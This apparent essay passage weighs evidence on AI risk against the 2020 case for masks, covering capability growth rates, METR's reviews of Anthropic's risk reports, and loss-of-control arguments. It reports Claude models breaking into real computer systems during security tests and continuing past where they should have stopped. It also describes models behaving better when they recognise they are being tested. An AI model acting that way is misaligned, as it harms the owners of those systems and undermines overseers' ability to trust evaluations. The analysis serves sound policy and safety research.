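AI improves so quickly that a slow study may describe models few people still use. METR tracks each model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's tasks, which largely involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace continues, the time horizon will grow by a factor of 2^(*t* ÷ 3.6) during the *t* months a study takes to run and publish.

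| Time to run and publish | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.3 | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 times |
| 24 months | 6.7 | 100 times |

This delay weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. If last year's model could help a beginner make a pathogen, this year's probably can too, unless its developer has added better safeguards. But this year's model might be able to help even if last year's could not. Suppose models become dangerous in some way once they can complete tasks of a certain length. A one-year study that finds no danger is reassuring about the models on sale when it comes out only if the model it tested could complete only tasks less than a tenth as long.

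The calculation may overstate the problem for biology. Epoch AI, a research organization, found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. AI's skill at coaching someone in a laboratory may improve more slowly, and nobody has measured its doubling time.

Researchers could shorten the delay by running an uplift trial continuously, as RECOVERY did with drugs. Each month, they would enroll new people and randomly assign them to the newest model or to no AI. Hong and colleagues added new models during their trial as companies released them, so their result describes a mixture of models.

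Faster studies will take a lot of skilled work, because tests that current models can't easily pass also take people a long time. If two experts each attempt 50 tasks that take 32 hours apiece, they will work 3,200 hours in total. By the time they finish, the next model may do the tasks easily.

### Risks that no trial can reach

For loss of control, researchers depend on tests of behavior, on incidents and on argument. Each has a weakness that a trial would avoid.

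Researchers test a model's behavior by putting it in an invented situation and seeing whether it deceives people or breaks rules. A model that recognizes the test may behave better than it would otherwise. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) listed this among its main limitations, along with the chance that abilities or tendencies change suddenly as models grow. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wrote that outsiders can hardly tell whether training has made a model safer or just better at the tests.

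Incidents are more realistic because nobody designed them. In four cases, Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched for such cases. Its first scan, of about 141,000 records, found three but missed a set of records that contained the fourth. A much wider scan of about 481 million records found no others as serious. This is useful evidence, but the company searched its own records and used Claude to review the records its first filter had flagged.

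People also disagree about what the incidents mean. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. According to the critics Mowshowitz quoted, Anthropic had also written to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the faulty setup, and later retreated from that claim. The setup explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they kept going when the evidence suggested that the systems were real.

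The argument about future systems goes furthest beyond the data. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction, make it in four steps in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). They argue that AI will not stop at human ability, that much more capable systems will pursue goals, that those goals will very likely be wrong, and that such systems would be lethal. If each step had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, all four would have a 66% chance of being true. At 70% each, the chance would be 24%. No trial provides these probabilities, so people who agree about current models can still disagree greatly about the conclusion.

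### METR's review of October 2026

Anthropic's August report used all these kinds of evidence to argue that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (those pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

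These judgments are consistent. A surveyor can think that a house probably won't burn down and still find that nobody has checked the wiring properly. Whether the models should be available depends on who has the burden of proof. This evidence would leave them available if a government has to show that a catastrophe is imminent before it can block a model, as in Anthropic's draft bill, but would keep them off the market if a developer has to rule out misalignment first.

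METR's main reason for agreeing is that models can't yet do much harm, and that reason will weaken as they become more capable. A safety case based on good training or reliable monitoring might last longer.

Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it removed nothing.

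METR had much more access for a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It again agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This is a problem for the proposal that governments agree in advance what to do when AI reaches a certain ability, because people may not be able to tell when it has. Anthropic's best tests of this ability were no longer informative, because its models had reached the top of the scale.

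### Masks and AI compared

| | Masks in April 2020 | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Many deaths, already rising | From fraud to, in some forecasts, human extinction |
| Cost of the measure | Low for advice, higher for a legal requirement | Low for reporting duties, very high for a halt |
| Reversibility | Governments could withdraw advice within days | Companies can remove safeguards, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded |
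| Mechanism | Measured for particles, uncertain for infections | Partly measured for help with biology, mostly argued for loss of control |
| Who holds the evidence | Mostly public | Mostly developers |
| Who gains from delay | No obvious industry | Developers that face restrictions |

The greater the possible harm, the less likely it has to be for a precaution to be worth taking, which favors precaution for AI. But the decision then also depends more on a probability that nobody can estimate well. Bensinger and colleagues quoted the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton as saying that he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and also as putting the threat to human existence at more than 50%.

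The most useful part of the comparison is therefore how much disruption a measure would cause. A measure that causes little disruption can be worth taking even when the probability is very uncertain. A duty to report incidents resembles advice to wear masks. A halt to AI development is closer to a lockdown, since it would stop a great deal of useful work, including medical research that might save lives. Other measures fall in between. According to Cotra, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that they had slowed some training to improve safety.

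Trial advocates feared that governments would keep mask rules even after the evidence turned against them. Voluntary AI safeguards carry the opposite risk, because a company can drop them when they become expensive. A halt to AI development imposed by law would be harder to reverse, but a government could still lift it, whereas a permanent loss of control over AI could not be reversed.

The mechanism is better established for masks than for AI risk. For biological risk, written tests are comparable to the filter experiments, and the laboratory trial shows why nobody should treat a good score as proof of danger. For loss of control, most steps have no agreed measurement. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, thought most current models were pretty well aligned but remained very worried about later ones.

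The largest difference between masks and AI risk is access to evidence. Anyone with enough money could have run a mask trial and published the result, but a researcher who wants to know how Anthropic's unreleased models behave has to ask Anthropic. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. That may be sincere, and faster competitors could add to the danger, but readers still have to take METR's conclusion largely on trust. METR also said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it would not settle every dispute.

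Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argued that companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to verify. She wanted companies and outside investigators to produce far more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists could judge it. Mask researchers already had published evidence that others could check. For example, critics could recalculate the Bangladesh result because the researchers had published their counts.

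AI developers can also earn large sums while lawmakers wait for proof, whereas no industry obviously stood to gain from a delay in recommending masks. But a developer that already has strict safeguards may gain from a law that imposes them on its rivals.

### The missing deaths

A skeptic can accept everything that mask advocates said in 2020 and still reject precautions against losing control of AI. In April 2020 people were dying of COVID-19 every day, and the only doubt was whether masks would help. Countries with few cases could see from Italy what an outbreak could do. AI has no comparable example, since nobody is known to have died because a system escaped human control. Governments therefore have to guess both whether the harm will happen and whether a measure would prevent it.

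The break-even rule shows how much this matters. Let *h* be the chance that the harm happens if nobody acts. A measure is then worth its cost if

*h* × *p* × *B* > *C*.

For COVID-19 in April 2020, *h* was practically 1, so it could be left out. If *h* is 1%, a measure has to impose a hundredth of the burden, or prevent a hundred times as much harm, to break even. This is a stronger objection to a halt than to reporting duties, which impose little burden and would help people estimate *h*.

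One reply is that the absence of deaths so far is weak evidence about systems that do not exist yet. Hubinger expected current models to be mostly safe and later ones to be dangerous, so the absence of deaths fits both his view and the view that there is no danger at all. Waiting for deaths is also risky if the first serious failure might be too large to recover from. In an epidemic, a government that waits for deaths can still act, but it acts late because deaths come weeks after infections.

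The skeptic can fairly answer that a theory compatible with any safe record is hard to test. People who worry about loss of control need to say what they expect to see before a catastrophe. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) urged lawmakers to rely on facts about what AI systems have done. The Claude break-ins, for example, show that a capable model can pursue a task past the point where it should have stopped, but they don't show a model seeking power or trying to escape its developers. If models repeatedly did either in real use and hid it, the case for burdensome restrictions would be much stronger, even if nobody had died.
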